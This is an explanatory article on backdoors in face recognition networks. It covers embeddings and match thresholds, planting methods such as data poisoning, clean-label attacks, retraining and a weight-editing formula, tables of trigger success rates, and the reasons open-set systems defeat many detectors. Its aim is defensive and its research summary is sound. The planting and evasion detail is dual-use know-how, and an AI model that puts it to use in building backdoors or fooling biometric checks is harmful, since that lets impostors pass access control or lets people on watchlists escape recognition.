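# Detecting hidden backdoors in face and biometric recognition models

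## What is a backdoor in a face recognition model?

Face recognition software uses an image of a person's face to identify them or to check whether they are who they claim to be. Phones and laptops use it to unlock, airports use it at automated border gates, and some employers use it instead of badges. Modern systems rely on deep neural networks, which learn from large collections of labelled photographs to tell faces apart.

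A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker puts into such a network, usually during training. The network works as it should on ordinary faces, but when an image contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose in advance, it gives the result the attacker wants. In face recognition, that usually means mistaking one person for another. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017) gives the example of an office that has replaced its badge readers with cameras. An attacker who has planted a backdoor can pass for an employee with access to most of the building.

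The risk comes largely from how organisations obtain these models. Few organisations collect the photographs, train the network and install it without outside help, so an outsider often has a chance to tamper with the data, the training or the finished file.

### From an image to a match

A face recognition system runs several programs in sequence. *SoK* (Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues, 2025), a study of backdoors in complete systems, describes a typical sequence. A detector network finds the face in a photograph and marks landmarks on it. The software then crops the face and aligns it to a standard position. An antispoofing network checks that a live person is in front of the camera, and a feature extractor turns the aligned face into an embedding, which is a list of numbers. The extractors in the study reduce a crop of 112 by 112 pixels in three colours, or 37,632 values, to an embedding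 of 512 numbers.

No single number in an embedding means much. What matters is how close two embeddings are to each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in a 512-dimensional space:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the two arrows, so only their directions affect the similarity. Arrows that point the same way have a similarity of 1, and arrows at right angles have a similarity of 0. Many systems instead use cosine distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, so a small distance means a likely match.

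The system's operator sets a threshold on this distance, and the system treats two images closer than the threshold as the same person. To enrol someone, the system photographs them once, computes an embedding and stores it in a database called the gallery. In verification (1:1), a person claims an identity, for example by entering a number or presenting a passport, and the system compares a new image with the one record stored for that identity. In identification (1:N), the person claims no identity, and the system searches the whole gallery for a record that is close enough.

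This design can produce two kinds of error. The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts as the same person. The false non-match rate is the share of comparisons between two images of one person that it wrongly rejects. Loosening the threshold raises the false match rate and lowers the false non-match rate. Choosing a threshold is harder for identification because each search involves so many comparisons. With a false match rate of one in a million and a gallery of a million people, a search for someone who isn't in it would produce about one false match on average.

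A threshold works better when each person's embeddings form a tight cluster with wide gaps between clusters, and training with a margin loss encourages this. A loss is the score that training tries to minimise. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used margin loss. During training, the network's final layer holds one direction for each person in the training set, which acts as a centre for that person's images. Ordinary training only requires an image to lie nearer to its own centre than to any other. ArcFace adds a fixed angle, 0.5 radians or about 29 degrees, to the angle between the image and its own centre before computing the loss. An image 30 degrees from its centre is therefore scored as if it were about 59 degrees away, so the network has to place it closer to the centre to get a low loss. After training, the developers discard the final layer and keep only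 the part that produces embeddings, which is why the model can compare people who were never in its training set.

### Triggers, impostors and victims

In an impersonation backdoor, the impostor presents the trigger and the model then identifies them as the victim. The attack success rate is the share of triggered test images that produce the intended result. In a system that compares embeddings, this rate depends on the match threshold, since a triggered face whose embedding is fairly close to the victim's may match at a loose threshold but not at a strict one.

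A simple formula describes how to put a trigger into an image. In the notation of Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues (2024), in *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection*, it reads:

x' = (1 − m) * x + m * p

Here x is the original image and x' is the triggered one. The pattern p contains the attacker's design, and the mask m sets how strongly the pattern shows at each point. Both are arrays of the same size as the image. The 1 stands for an array of ones, and the asterisk means multiplying each value by the value at the same position in the other array.

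The first example is a small patch, a checkerboard of 20 by 20 pixels on the cheek. The mask is 1 at those 400 pixels and 0 everywhere else. The formula reduces to x' = p inside the patch, so the checkerboard replaces the skin, and to x' = x outside it, so the rest of the photograph is unchanged. On a crop of 112 by 112 pixels, the patch covers about 3% of the image.

For a transparent overlay, the mask holds a fraction, say 0.2, at every position. Each value in the new image is then 80% photograph and 20% pattern. If a pixel has a brightness of 200 and the pattern has 50 at that point, the result is 0.8 × 200 + 0.2 × 50 = 170. The patch would have changed the same pixel to 50. Unnervik and colleagues point out that a projector can create this kind of blend physically by casting a pattern onto a face. Le Roux and colleagues write the formula with an on-off mask and a separate transparency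 setting, but the arithmetic is the same.

Some triggers, such as a filter that ages a face or adds a smile, change each photograph differently, so no single m and p describe them.

Backdoors also differ in who can use them and whom that person can impersonate. A one-to-one backdoor works for only one impostor. Unnervik and colleagues choose two people at random, an impostor and a victim, and train the model to mistake the impostor for the victim when the trigger is present. Without the trigger, the model recognises both correctly. It should not mistake anyone else wearing the same trigger for the victim.

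With an all-to-one backdoor, the model identifies anyone who wears the trigger as the same person. If the model chooses among a fixed list of names, the attacker simply picks one of them. A model that compares embeddings has no such list, but Le Roux and colleagues describe how an attacker can get around this. The backdoor maps every face with the trigger to roughly the same region of the embedding space. An insider, perhaps an employee paid by the attacker, enrols while wearing the trigger, and anyone else who wears it can then match the insider's record. The "victim" being impersonated is therefore an accomplice, and the attack harms whoever relies on the system to keep strangers out.

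A master-face backdoor allows the broadest impersonation, because the triggered face matches many enrolled people. Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) introduced the idea in *A Master Key Backdoor for Universal Impersonation Attack against DNN-based Face Verification*, using the attacker's own face as the trigger. They used a Siamese network, which passes two images through identical branches and compares the results to estimate the probability that both show the same person. They trained it to report a match whenever one of the two images showed the attacker. The attacker does not have to know in advance whom to impersonate, and can pass for people who enrol after the backdoor is in place. The backdoor has to respond to any new photograph of the attacker, since the camera takes one at each attempt.

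*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) cites a success rate of more than 90% for the attack with 1% of the training data altered. That figure comes from a Siamese network whose training the attacker fully controlled. Master-face backdoors are the most alarming of these attacks, but how widely they work is the least certain, because Le Roux and colleagues report limitations when they try them on extractors trained with a margin loss.

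### A worked example

Unnervik and colleagues illustrate a one-to-one backdoor with two actors. Bruce Lee is the impostor, Rowan Atkinson is the victim, and the trigger is a checkerboard pattern.

| | Atkinson | Lee | Lee with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Atkinson** | 0.12 | 1.32 | 0.19 |
| **Lee** | 1.11 | 0.09 | 0.87 |

The threshold is 0.25. In the first two columns, the system works correctly. Two images of Atkinson are 0.12 apart and two images of Lee are 0.09 apart, so both pairs match. When an image of one man is compared with an image of the other, the distances are 1.32 and 1.11, far above the threshold, so the system rejects both pairs.

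The last column shows the backdoor's effect. With the checkerboard, Lee is only 0.19 from Atkinson, below 0.25, so the system accepts him as Atkinson. He is also 0.87 from his own untriggered image, so the system no longer recognises him as Lee. In a clean model the checkerboard would make little difference, and the two distances would stay near the 1.32 and 0.09 in the column beside it.

A stricter threshold offers little protection here. The operator would have to set it below 0.19 to reject the triggered image, but two genuine images of Atkinson are 0.12 apart. Photographs of one person vary with pose, lighting and age, so a threshold between those values would probably reject many legitimate users. A more effective backdoor would place the triggered face as close to the victim as the victim's own photographs are to each other, leaving no threshold that separates them.

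### Why accuracy tests pass a backdoored model

A buyer normally checks a face recognition model by running it on labelled photographs and counting the errors. None of those photographs contains the trigger, so the test measures only the model's behaviour on ordinary photographs, which the attacker deliberately preserved.

A backdoor can lower a model's accuracy only slightly. Unnervik and colleagues trained backdoored versions of FaceNet, a face recognition network, on CASIA-WebFace, a public collection of almost 500,000 photographs of 10,575 people. Without a backdoor, the network was about 86% accurate. With a backdoor triggered by a large checkerboard, its accuracy averaged 84.4%, and the attack succeeded 98.7% of the time. Accuracy here means how often the network picked the right person from the training list for a photograph held back from training, not the error rate of a working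 verification system. Someone with a clean copy of the same network might notice a loss of less than two points. A buyer with only the downloaded model has no clean copy to compare it with, and could easily attribute the lower accuracy to the choice of data or training settings.

A one-to-one backdoor is also hard to find by chance. Among 10,575 people there are about 112 million ways to pick an impostor and a victim. The backdoor affects only one of those pairs, and only when the trigger is in the picture.

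Planting a backdoor this discreet takes some work, though. When Unnervik and colleagues used a much smaller trigger, a white square around a black pixel, the average success rate fell to 39% and varied widely between networks. Some networks had high overall accuracy and a high attack success rate but no longer recognised the impostor or the victim in ordinary photographs. The researchers therefore counted a backdoor as successful only if the network scored at least 80% on all four measures: overall accuracy, attack success, and recognition of the impostor and of the victim without the trigger. A tester who checked accuracy person by person might notice a failure to recognise one of them, but one person's errors barely change an average over ten thousand people. Voth, Dane and colleagues (2025), in *Effective Backdoor Learning on Open-Set Face Recognition Systems*, likewise found that attack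 methods designed for a fixed list of people perform poorly on models that compare embeddings, and they developed a new loss function to make the backdoor work.

It is hard to say whether anyone has used such a backdoor outside the laboratory. In *Performing and Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Face Recognition Algorithms*, Unnervik (2024) wrote that he knew of no case of a backdoor hidden in a model's weights, the numbers a model learns in training, being found in real use. This is weak reassurance, because ordinary testing would not reveal a well-made backdoor and thorough detection methods were lacking at the time. Unnervik separates this threat from a better documented one. A security firm had found about a hundred models on Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing models, whose files could run malicious code on the computer that loaded them. People call those models "backdoored" too, but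 their malicious code is ordinary program code that analysts can take apart and read, whereas a backdoor in the weights consists only of numbers among millions of others.

### Adversarial examples and presentation attacks

Two other attacks on face recognition can look much like a backdoor attack to a guard standing beside the camera, but they call for different defences.

An adversarial example is an input crafted to fool a finished model that nobody has tampered with. The best-known case in face recognition is a pair of glasses with a printed pattern that makes the model mistake the wearer for somebody else. The attacker finds the pattern by optimisation, adjusting it step by step until the model makes the desired mistake, and has to accept whatever odd design results. To create a backdoor, the attacker instead chooses the pattern first and then trains the model to respond to it, so the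 trigger can be an ordinary pair of reading glasses. A defender can inspect a model for signs of a planted trigger, but this will not stop the printed glasses, which work on models that don't have one.

The line between backdoors and adversarial examples is not always clear. Le Roux and colleagues tested an attack in which an insider enrols wearing an optimised mask, and other people later wear the same mask to match the insider's record. In use, this looks exactly like an all-to-one backdoor. But the model is clean, and Le Roux and colleagues class the attack as an adversarial example at enrolment.

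A presentation attack, also called spoofing, puts a fake in front of the camera, such as a printed photo of the victim, a video on a screen, or a mask. The fake usually works by looking like the victim, and it exploits a model that is working as intended, since a good feature extractor also recognises people from photographs. Antispoofing software looks for signs of the fake, such as the flatness of paper. A backdoor trigger does not have to resemble the victim. It may be a real moustache on a real face, which gives antispoofing software no fake to detect. That software is also a trained model and can have a backdoor itself, a threat that *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) sets out to demonstrate.

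### The vocabulary of detection

Defenders use offline detection to judge a whole model before deciding whether to install it, but they must do so without having seen the attacker's trigger. Run-time detection checks each image while the system is operating. This gives defenders a chance to catch the trigger, since the attacker must eventually show it, but it can never certify a model as clean, because a month without an alarm may only mean that nobody has tried the backdoor yet.

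Methods also differ in the access they need. White-box access lets the defender see the model's weights and internal values, while black-box access shows only its outputs, such as an embedding or a match score. A company that rents face recognition through an online service normally has black-box access, which rules out many methods. Papers on attacks use the same two terms for the attacker's position. Le Roux and colleagues, for example, call an attack black-box when the attacker can alter training data but does not control the training itself.

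A detector's false-alarm rate is the share of harmless images or clean models that it flags. Its miss rate is the share of backdoor activations or backdoored models that it lets through. Published names for these rates vary and can be confusing. Unnervik and colleagues, for instance, borrow "false match rate" and "false non-match rate" from biometrics, with "match" meaning that the detector found nothing wrong. Their false match rate is therefore a miss rate, not the rate at which two people are mistaken for each other. Their tests also include clean models shown images with a trigger, such as a checkerboard on the cheek. The trigger activates nothing in a clean model, so flagging it counts as a false alarm.

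As with the matching threshold, lowering one of a detector's error rates usually raises the other, and the acceptable balance depends on what the detector examines. An offline detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would wrongly reject one clean model in a hundred, which a buyer can probably accept. At a border gate that handles 10,000 honest travellers a day, a run-time detector with the same rate would stop about 100 of them.

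## How is a backdoor planted, and what can serve as its trigger?

An attacker can plant a backdoor in a face recognition model by tampering with the training photographs, the training program, or the finished model file. Each route requires different access and leaves different evidence. For example, doctored photographs stay in the training set, where a careful reviewer may find them, but a company that downloads only the finished model never sees that set.

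### Photographs with false labels

The simplest way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds altered examples to the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) demonstrated this in *BadNets* on models that recognize handwritten digits and traffic signs. They copied some of the training images, added a small trigger to each copy, and gave the copies the label they wanted the model to produce. The network learned its normal task from the unaltered images, and it learned from the copies to give the attacker's answer whenever the trigger appeared.

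For the digits, a single bright pixel in the corner was enough to trigger the backdoor. The backdoored networks made at most 0.17 percentage points more errors on clean digits than a network without the backdoor, and the attack still worked when triggered copies made up only 10% of the training set. For the traffic signs, a yellow square made the network classify 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The network also misclassified a real stop sign near the researchers' office after they stuck a Post-it note on it.

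These networks are small and old, so the success rates are mostly of historical interest, but one finding remains more relevant. In the traffic-sign networks, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons in the last image-processing layer that became active only when the trigger was in the picture. A defender who can see a model's internal values can therefore look for neurons like these.

The attacker in that study ran the whole training. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* applied the method to face recognition with a much weaker attacker, who could add photographs but had seen neither the model nor the rest of the data. The researchers trained a closed-set model on data from a collection of about 600,000 video frames of 1,283 people. They pasted a picture of purple sunglasses onto 57 faces and labelled them all as the victim. The trained model then identified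 about 90% of test faces with those sunglasses as the victim. Its accuracy on ordinary faces stayed between 97.5% and 98%, compared with 97.83% for a clean model. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) later reproduced the sunglasses backdoor with a 100% success rate.

The same researchers needed only five poisoned images when the trigger was a single photograph of an impostor. That attack succeeded in all ten trials, but the test images were the photograph itself and noisy copies of it, so the result is little evidence of whether a fresh photograph of the impostor would work.

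Fifty-seven poisoned images would be easier to find by checking each person's images separately than by searching the whole collection. They would be only about one in ten thousand of its 600,000 images, but the average person has about 470, so they would make up roughly a tenth of the victim's file. They would also show other people's faces.

Cruder checks did not detect the poisoning. Counting the images per person did not help because the number already varied widely in the clean data, and discarding the 5% of images farthest from the average image removed none of the poisoned ones. An attacker can make poisoned images even harder for a reviewer to spot by using a faint trigger in training and a full-strength one later. With the purple sunglasses at only 20% opacity in the training photographs, 57 poisoned images still produced a success rate above 90% for fully visible sunglasses.

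### Photographs with true labels

The clearest evidence of this kind of poisoning is a face labeled with the wrong name. An attacker can avoid this by adding the trigger only to photographs of the victim, which keep their correct labels. Because the trigger then appears almost only with the victim's name, the model may learn to treat it as a sign of the victim, even on another person's face. Pasquini and Böhme (2020), in *Trembling triggers*, cite a 2019 attack by Barni, Kallas and Tondi that poisons the training set without false labels.

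The attacker must be able to alter photographs filed under the victim's name. Because the model can already recognise the victim from the face, it is less likely to learn the trigger, so the attacker will usually have to alter a larger share of those photographs. A reviewer who checks faces against names will find nothing wrong. The remaining clue is an object or pattern that appears in unusually many pictures of one person, but even that may be innocent, since plenty of people wear the same glasses in every photograph.

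Researchers often call this clean-label poisoning. The name also covers some attacks that make a model misread a few specific images but have no trigger that works on others, as *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) points out.

### Retraining a published model

An attacker without access to the original training data can plant a backdoor by retraining a finished model. The classic example is TrojanNN, which Liu, Ma and colleagues presented in *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018). As Pasquini and Böhme describe it, the attacker uses optimisation to derive a trigger pattern that suits the existing network, rather than choosing an arbitrary one, then retrains the network with some extra images that carry the pattern. The trigger is usually an odd-looking patch, such as a small square of coloured texture.

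Pasquini and Böhme tested a backdoored face recognition model released by the TrojanNN researchers. The model is closed-set, so it matches every face to one of 2,622 people. It was 75% accurate on clean photographs, three points below the original model. The trigger worked on 89% of faces of the people it was trained to recognize and on nearly all faces of other people. Because the attacker started from a published model, a defender may be able to find the original and compare the two.

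When Pasquini and Böhme distorted or covered the trigger, the backdoored model still misidentified some faces, almost always as the victim. An age-estimation model retrained in the same way showed a similar bias. Even with the trigger completely covered, it assigned at least 40% of faces to the attacker's chosen age group. The original model was only about 55% accurate, so there were many mistakes to redirect. The researchers suggest that this bias could help defenders detect a backdoor, though a highly accurate model would make far fewer mistakes to study.

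Retraining a model does not reliably remove its backdoor. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored model for American traffic signs and retrained its final layers, as a buyer might, to read Swedish ones. The new model's accuracy fell from 74.9% on clean signs to 61.6% on signs with the trigger. The same trigger lowered the accuracy of an equivalent model trained without the backdoor by only 2.5 points.

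### A changed training loss

An attacker who runs the training can also change the loss. Poisoning already adds something to it, as a formula from Wenger and colleagues makes plain. In words:

total loss = loss on clean images with their true labels + loss on triggered images with the victim's label

With ordinary poisoning, the second part of the loss arises only because the altered images are in the data, and an honest developer minimises it without knowing it is there. An attacker who controls training can give that part more weight or add further parts. For example, the attacker could penalise unusual internal values on triggered images, since many detectors look for those values.

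In face recognition, control over training matters most for models that compare embeddings. Guo, Tondi and Barni had this control when they planted their master-face backdoor, and Voth and colleagues designed a new loss function because existing attacks worked poorly on such models. *FaceHack* (Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos, 2020) lists changing the loss among several specialised techniques that need less poisoned data and get past some defences but restrict the choice of trigger. The buyer receives only a file of weights, with no photographs to inspect, so any evidence has to come from the model's behaviour or its internal values. The attacker may have trained the model to keep those internal values looking normal.

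### Editing the weights

The attacks described so far all involve training. In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) planted a backdoor without training, using simple arithmetic on the last layer of a feature extractor. The attacker needs the model file and some photographs of the people concerned, but no training data and no knowledge of who will be in the gallery. The method works on open-set models, and the trigger is a person's own face.

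It relies on the geometry of embeddings. If each embedding is an arrow from the centre of a globe, photographs of one person form a narrow bundle of arrows. Averaging them gives the direction in which the bundle points. Call that direction u, with a length of 1. The edit removes from every embedding e the part that lies along u:

e' = e − (e · u) u

Suppose u points to the north pole. The edit flattens the globe onto the plane of the equator. The person's arrows all pointed almost straight up, so they shrink to short stubs that point in every direction from the centre. The system compares only directions, so it treats these stubs like full-length arrows. Two arrows that pointed just to either side of the pole now point in opposite directions.

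Suppose the embeddings of two photographs of the same person are vectors of length 1, each with a component of 0.9 along u. Removing that component leaves a vector of length √(1 − 0.81), or about 0.44, which reflects whatever differs between the photographs, such as pose and lighting. Assuming the two remaining vectors are perpendicular, as unrelated directions in a 512-dimensional space nearly are, the edit reduces the similarity between the photographs from 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to 0. The system would then no longer match the photographs, which could help someone on a watchlist avoid recognition.

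The edit barely changes other people's embeddings, because a typical stranger's embedding is nearly at right angles to u and so has almost nothing for the edit to remove. On average, only 1/512 of its squared length, about 0.2%, lies along any one direction.

To make two people match each other, the attacker removes the difference between their average directions. In two dimensions, if one person's average direction is (1, 0) and the other's is (0, 1), the difference is (1, −1), and removing everything that lies along it leaves both people at (0.5, 0.5). For two people at right angles, this edit also doubles the cosine distance between photographs of the same person. A distance of 0.15 would become 0.3, which might exceed the threshold for a match. Zehavi and colleagues compensate by stretching the space along the merged direction, which brings the photographs' directions closer together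 again. The merger works both ways, so the victim can also pass for the impostor.

The researchers tested the edits on a FaceNet model, using Labeled Faces in the Wild, a standard collection of face pairs, and a harder version in which the mismatched pairs show people who look alike.

| | Standard pairs | Harder pairs |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy of the clean model** | 99.35% | 94.85% |
| **One person no longer matches themselves** | 97.41% | 99.48% |
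| **Two people match each other** | 94.82% | 77.48% |

The last two rows give attack success rates. Accuracy for everyone else fell by less than 0.2 points in every case. The harder pairs affect the two attacks differently because they require a stricter match threshold, which hinders impersonation but helps someone avoid being recognised.

The edited model matched photographs of Morgan Freeman with photographs of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time, despite their obvious difference in appearance. Ten separate edits in one model, each hiding a different celebrity, reduced its overall accuracy only from 99.35% to 98.87%. By comparison, Zehavi and colleagues put the average success rate of an earlier weight-editing attack, by Dumford and Scheirer (2020), at about 37%. Zehavi and colleagues tested two sets of weights, both from the same kind of network, so the figures may differ for newer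 extractors.

The edit leaves a trace in the weights. A layer's weights form a matrix, and its singular values measure how strongly it passes on each independent direction. Ordinary training is noisy and normally leaves all of these values above zero, but removing a direction sets one to zero. A defender with white-box access can check for this without any photographs. However, Zehavi and colleagues also describe a variant that restores the missing value while keeping the backdoor. Comparing the file with the public original would show that only the last layer had changed, but legitimate fine-tuning often changes only that layer too. Methods that reconstruct a trigger have nothing to find, because there is no added pattern. Testing the model on the people the backdoor affects would expose the edit, but the defender doesn't know who they are.

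### Patches and overlays

Most of the other routes leave the attacker free to choose the trigger. A digital patch is the easiest trigger to plant and to see, but the least practical to use, because the attacker has to either alter the image after the camera has taken it or hold a printed copy up to the lens. A printed copy will never match the original exactly, so whether it works depends on how close a match the backdoor requires.

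Pasquini and Böhme distorted the TrojanNN square trigger in many ways and measured how often it still worked. Moving it or covering part of it lowered its success rate the most. Shrinking it had a much larger effect than enlarging it, and changing its sharpness had almost no effect. Some changes helped the attacker, such as raising the contrast or moving the square towards the middle of the image. Distortions too slight for the eye to notice never brought the success rate below 50%.

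Covering the upper left or the centre of the square weakened the trigger much more than covering the same number of pixels elsewhere. A detector that searches for the trigger may therefore recover only the part the model relies on, which could look quite different from what the attacker drew.

The researchers then printed the square and asked eight volunteers to hold it beside their faces in front of a webcam. The printed trigger succeeded about as often as the digital one in the same positions, although the model's confidence was generally lower. These results come from one closed-set model and one planting method, so they suggest which factors matter but don't establish limits for other systems.

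A transparent overlay is harder to see than a patch. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* blended a pattern of random coloured dots into 115 training photographs at 20% strength, which is hard to notice. The attack succeeded 97% of the time when the same pattern was blended into test photographs at 50% strength. But the pattern covers the whole image, so an attacker standing in front of a camera would struggle to reproduce it.

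### Glasses, tattoos and other worn objects

Worn objects avoid that problem, since the attacker can walk up to the camera wearing the trigger. In one of the most thorough tests, Wenger and colleagues took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, 535 without a trigger and 2,670 with one of seven ordinary objects. They then poisoned the training data of three closed-set models. The table gives the attack success rates when a quarter of the training images were poisoned.

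| Trigger | VGG16 | ResNet50 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Coloured dot stickers | 100% | 98% | 96% |
| Face tattoo, outline | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Face tattoo, filled in | 99% | 99% | 95% |
| Bandana | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| White tape | 98% | 95% | 81% |
| Clip-on earrings | 69% | 58% | 85% |

Earrings were the only trigger that clearly failed. Even on DenseNet, where the attack succeeded 85% of the time, the model's ordinary accuracy fell from 100% to 63%. Wenger and colleagues attribute the failure to the earrings' position, because the models relied mostly on the middle of the face and little on its edges. A defender can therefore narrow the search to objects on or near the eyes, nose and mouth.

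The 25% poisoning rate is far higher than the one image in ten thousand that sufficed for the purple sunglasses, but the two figures describe very different training sets. At the 25% rate, the set had only about 43 clean photographs of each volunteer and roughly 143 poisoned ones, all filed under the victim's name. About three quarters of the victim's file was therefore false, and anyone who opened it would have noticed. The experiment shows that models can learn worn triggers very well, but not that an attacker could plant them unnoticed in so small a collection.

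The earlier tests in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* used a large collection and gave less consistent results. Five people wore real sunglasses and reading glasses. With 40 poisoned images, the sunglasses triggered the backdoor every time for two of the five. For the other three, they still failed on some photographs with 200 poisoned images. Reading glasses worked less well, perhaps because they cover less of the face.

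The two studies also differ on whether an attacker needs real photographs of the trigger. In the 2017 tests, the attackers had to include real photographs of people wearing the glasses as well as edited ones. Wenger and colleagues found that a real object could activate a backdoor trained only on edited pictures of it. If they are right, an attacker does not need to photograph accomplices.

Trying on other accessories is unlikely to reveal such a backdoor, since different glasses never activated it in the 2017 tests. A trigger can evidently work from an unusual angle even when another pair of glasses does not, so a tester would have to guess the right object. *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025) presents a method for finding the trigger in a compromised network. The method placed the true trigger, such as green sunglasses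 or a red hat, among its top five candidates 74% of the time, compared with 56% for a brute-force search.

### Light, make-up, filters and expressions

A guard can ask someone to take off their sunglasses, so an attacker may prefer a trigger that nobody can remove, such as lighting. Zehavi and colleagues cite a 2020 attack, *Light Can Hack Your Face!*, in which particular lighting conditions activate the backdoor. But the attacker needs some control over the lighting at the camera, which may be difficult at a staffed border gate.

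Most of the evidence on make-up as a trigger comes from digitally applied make-up. Sarkar and colleagues used the photo-editing app FaceApp to apply filters that add make-up, age a face, make it look younger or add a smile. They used these filters as triggers for one-to-one backdoors in a closed-set model of ten celebrities. They also tried natural expressions as triggers for all-to-one backdoors in a second closed-set model of ten people.

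| Trigger | Success at the lower poisoning rate | Success at the higher poisoning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Old-age filter | 70% | 85% |
| Young-age filter | 67% | 95% |
| Smile filter | 82% | 89% |
| Make-up filter | 58% | 68% |
| Natural smile | 70% | 90% |
| Arched eyebrows | 40% | 70% |
| Narrowed eyes | 70% | 60% |
| Slightly open mouth | 30% | 80% |

The poisoning rates were 10% and 15% for the filters, and 33% and 50% for the expressions. The expression rates seem to be shares of the victim's photographs, not of the whole training set, since adding ten or twenty poisoned images to about twenty genuine ones would give those figures. Each expression had only ten test images, so a single image moves the result by ten percentage points, and the apparent drop for narrowed eyes means very little.

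The make-up filter was the weakest trigger of the filters. But a photo filter imitates real cosmetics poorly, because it also smooths the skin and brightens the picture. The temporary tattoos tested by Wenger and colleagues are closer to real make-up, and they worked at least 95% of the time. Bold markings on the face may make better triggers than a subtle cosmetic look, although none of these studies compared the two directly.

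Detectors designed to find a small, fixed pattern work less well when the trigger is a filter or a facial expression. The four filters altered between 78% and 88% of each image and changed each face differently. The filtered photographs still scored 94% to 97% on an automatic measure of visual similarity to the originals, and they would look like ordinary retouched pictures on a dating site or social network.

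Expressions have a drawback as triggers because honest users smile too, and a model with an all-to-one backdoor would mistake many of them for the victim. Sarkar and colleagues avoided this problem by using expressionless faces as the clean images. A buyer who tested their model on ordinary snapshots would probably see one name come up far too often. To pass an accuracy test, an attacker has to choose a rarer trigger or restrict the backdoor to a single impostor.

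## Why does open-set recognition make backdoors harder to detect?

Many backdoor detectors assume that a model chooses from a fixed list of answers, such as ten digits or a few dozen traffic signs. A defender can then check each answer for a hidden pattern that leads to it. Most working face recognition systems have no such list, because they compare people the model never saw in training. Few researchers have tested detectors in this setting. Of the eleven detection methods Unnervik compared, he listed only his own, which pairs two models, as tested on open-set recognition.

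### From a list of names to an embedding

A closed-set model and an open-set model can be the same network at different stages. Le Roux and colleagues call the final layer the head, and it has one direction for each person in the training set. For the 10,575 people in CASIA-WebFace and 512-number embeddings, the head contains about 5.4 million numbers.

For each image, the head measures the cosine similarity between the embedding and every stored direction. A formula called softmax then turns the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1. Leaving out the margin that losses such as ArcFace add during training, it reads:

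probability of person j = exp(s × similarity to j) / sum of exp(s × similarity to k) over every person k

Here exp is the exponential function, and s is a scaling factor that sets how strongly the formula favours the closest person.

If a model recognizes only three people and s is 10, an embedding with similarities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to them gives the first person a probability of 99.1%. A stranger's embedding with similarities of 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 still gives the first person 51%, because the probabilities must add up to 1 and the model has no "none of these" option.

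A closed-set system uses the head's probabilities to name someone, while an open-set system drops the head and relies on embeddings and a match threshold. At a threshold of, say, 0.4, the stranger in the example would match nobody. The operator can also add a new employee with a single photograph and no retraining, so open-set models suit border gates and office doors.

### What the defender can no longer check

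With a closed-set model, the defender has a complete list of the people an attacker could use a backdoor to impersonate. To look for an all-to-one backdoor, the defender can take each person in turn and search for a pattern that makes the model identify everyone as that person. A model trained on CASIA-WebFace would require 10,575 searches, which would take about a week if each took a minute.

One-to-one backdoors require far more searches because the trigger works for only one impostor, so the defender has to try every impostor with every victim. Each pair has to be searched in both directions, since a backdoor that lets Lee pass as Atkinson may not let Atkinson pass as Lee. At a minute each, searching all of the roughly 112 million ordered pairs would take about 213 years. Looking for one pattern that works on everybody wouldn't avoid this search, because the real trigger affects only one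 of the 10,574 possible impostors and its average effect across all of them would be close to zero.

Those numbers apply to a model with a fixed list of people. In an open-set system, the victim can be anyone who enrols and the impostor can be anyone who walks up to the camera. A company with 500 employees could check all 500 as possible victims, but the result would hold only until the next person enrolled. The company might find nothing in January even though the model contains a backdoor targeting a director who joins in June. An attacker with photographs of the director could have prepared the backdoor long before then.

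A defender can build a substitute for the missing classification head by averaging each user's embeddings and using the averages as the stored directions. This would give closed-set detectors a list of identities to check, but the list would cover only people the defender already knew about, and the defender would have to repeat the search as the gallery grew.

Some run-time detectors alter an image and check whether the model changes its answer. This is harder with an open-set model because it outputs an embedding instead of a name. A change from Atkinson to Lee is easy to see, but an embedding shifts a little with almost any alteration, so the defender has to decide how large a shift is suspicious. Checking for a change between "match" and "no match" is simpler, but the result then depends on the operator's threshold and on the record used for the comparison.

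Open-set models may give defenders one advantage in detecting all-to-one backdoors. The trigger draws different people's embeddings together, so a defender could search for a pattern that has this effect without choosing a victim first. This could easily produce false alarms, since a patch that hides most of the face might also draw embeddings together. The search would not help with a one-to-one backdoor, which moves only one person's embedding.

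Whoever trains the model can detect a backdoor more easily, because the list of identities still exists during training. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a model trained from scratch usually learns a poisoned identity faster than a genuine one. Their defence, early identity pruning, removes the best-recognised identity from the training data every 500 batches until ten are gone. In tests on five extractors, the attack success rate had dropped to zero by batch 3,000. The defence also removed nine genuine identities, but because the data contained thousands, the finished models performed about as well as normal ones. A buyer who downloads a finished model cannot use this method.

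### An accomplice in the gallery

An all-to-one backdoor in a closed-set model makes the model output one name from its list whenever the trigger is present. In an open-set model, the attacker has to create the matching record after the buyer installs the system.

In a false-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to training photographs of many people and labels them all as one person. The model learns to place any face with the trigger in one region of the embedding space. After training, the developers discard the classification head, and with it the label the attacker used. The person it named may never enrol in a system that uses the model, so even a defender who discovered the label would learn little about who was at risk.

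Once the system is running, an insider enrols while wearing the trigger, and an outsider wearing the same trigger then matches the insider's record.

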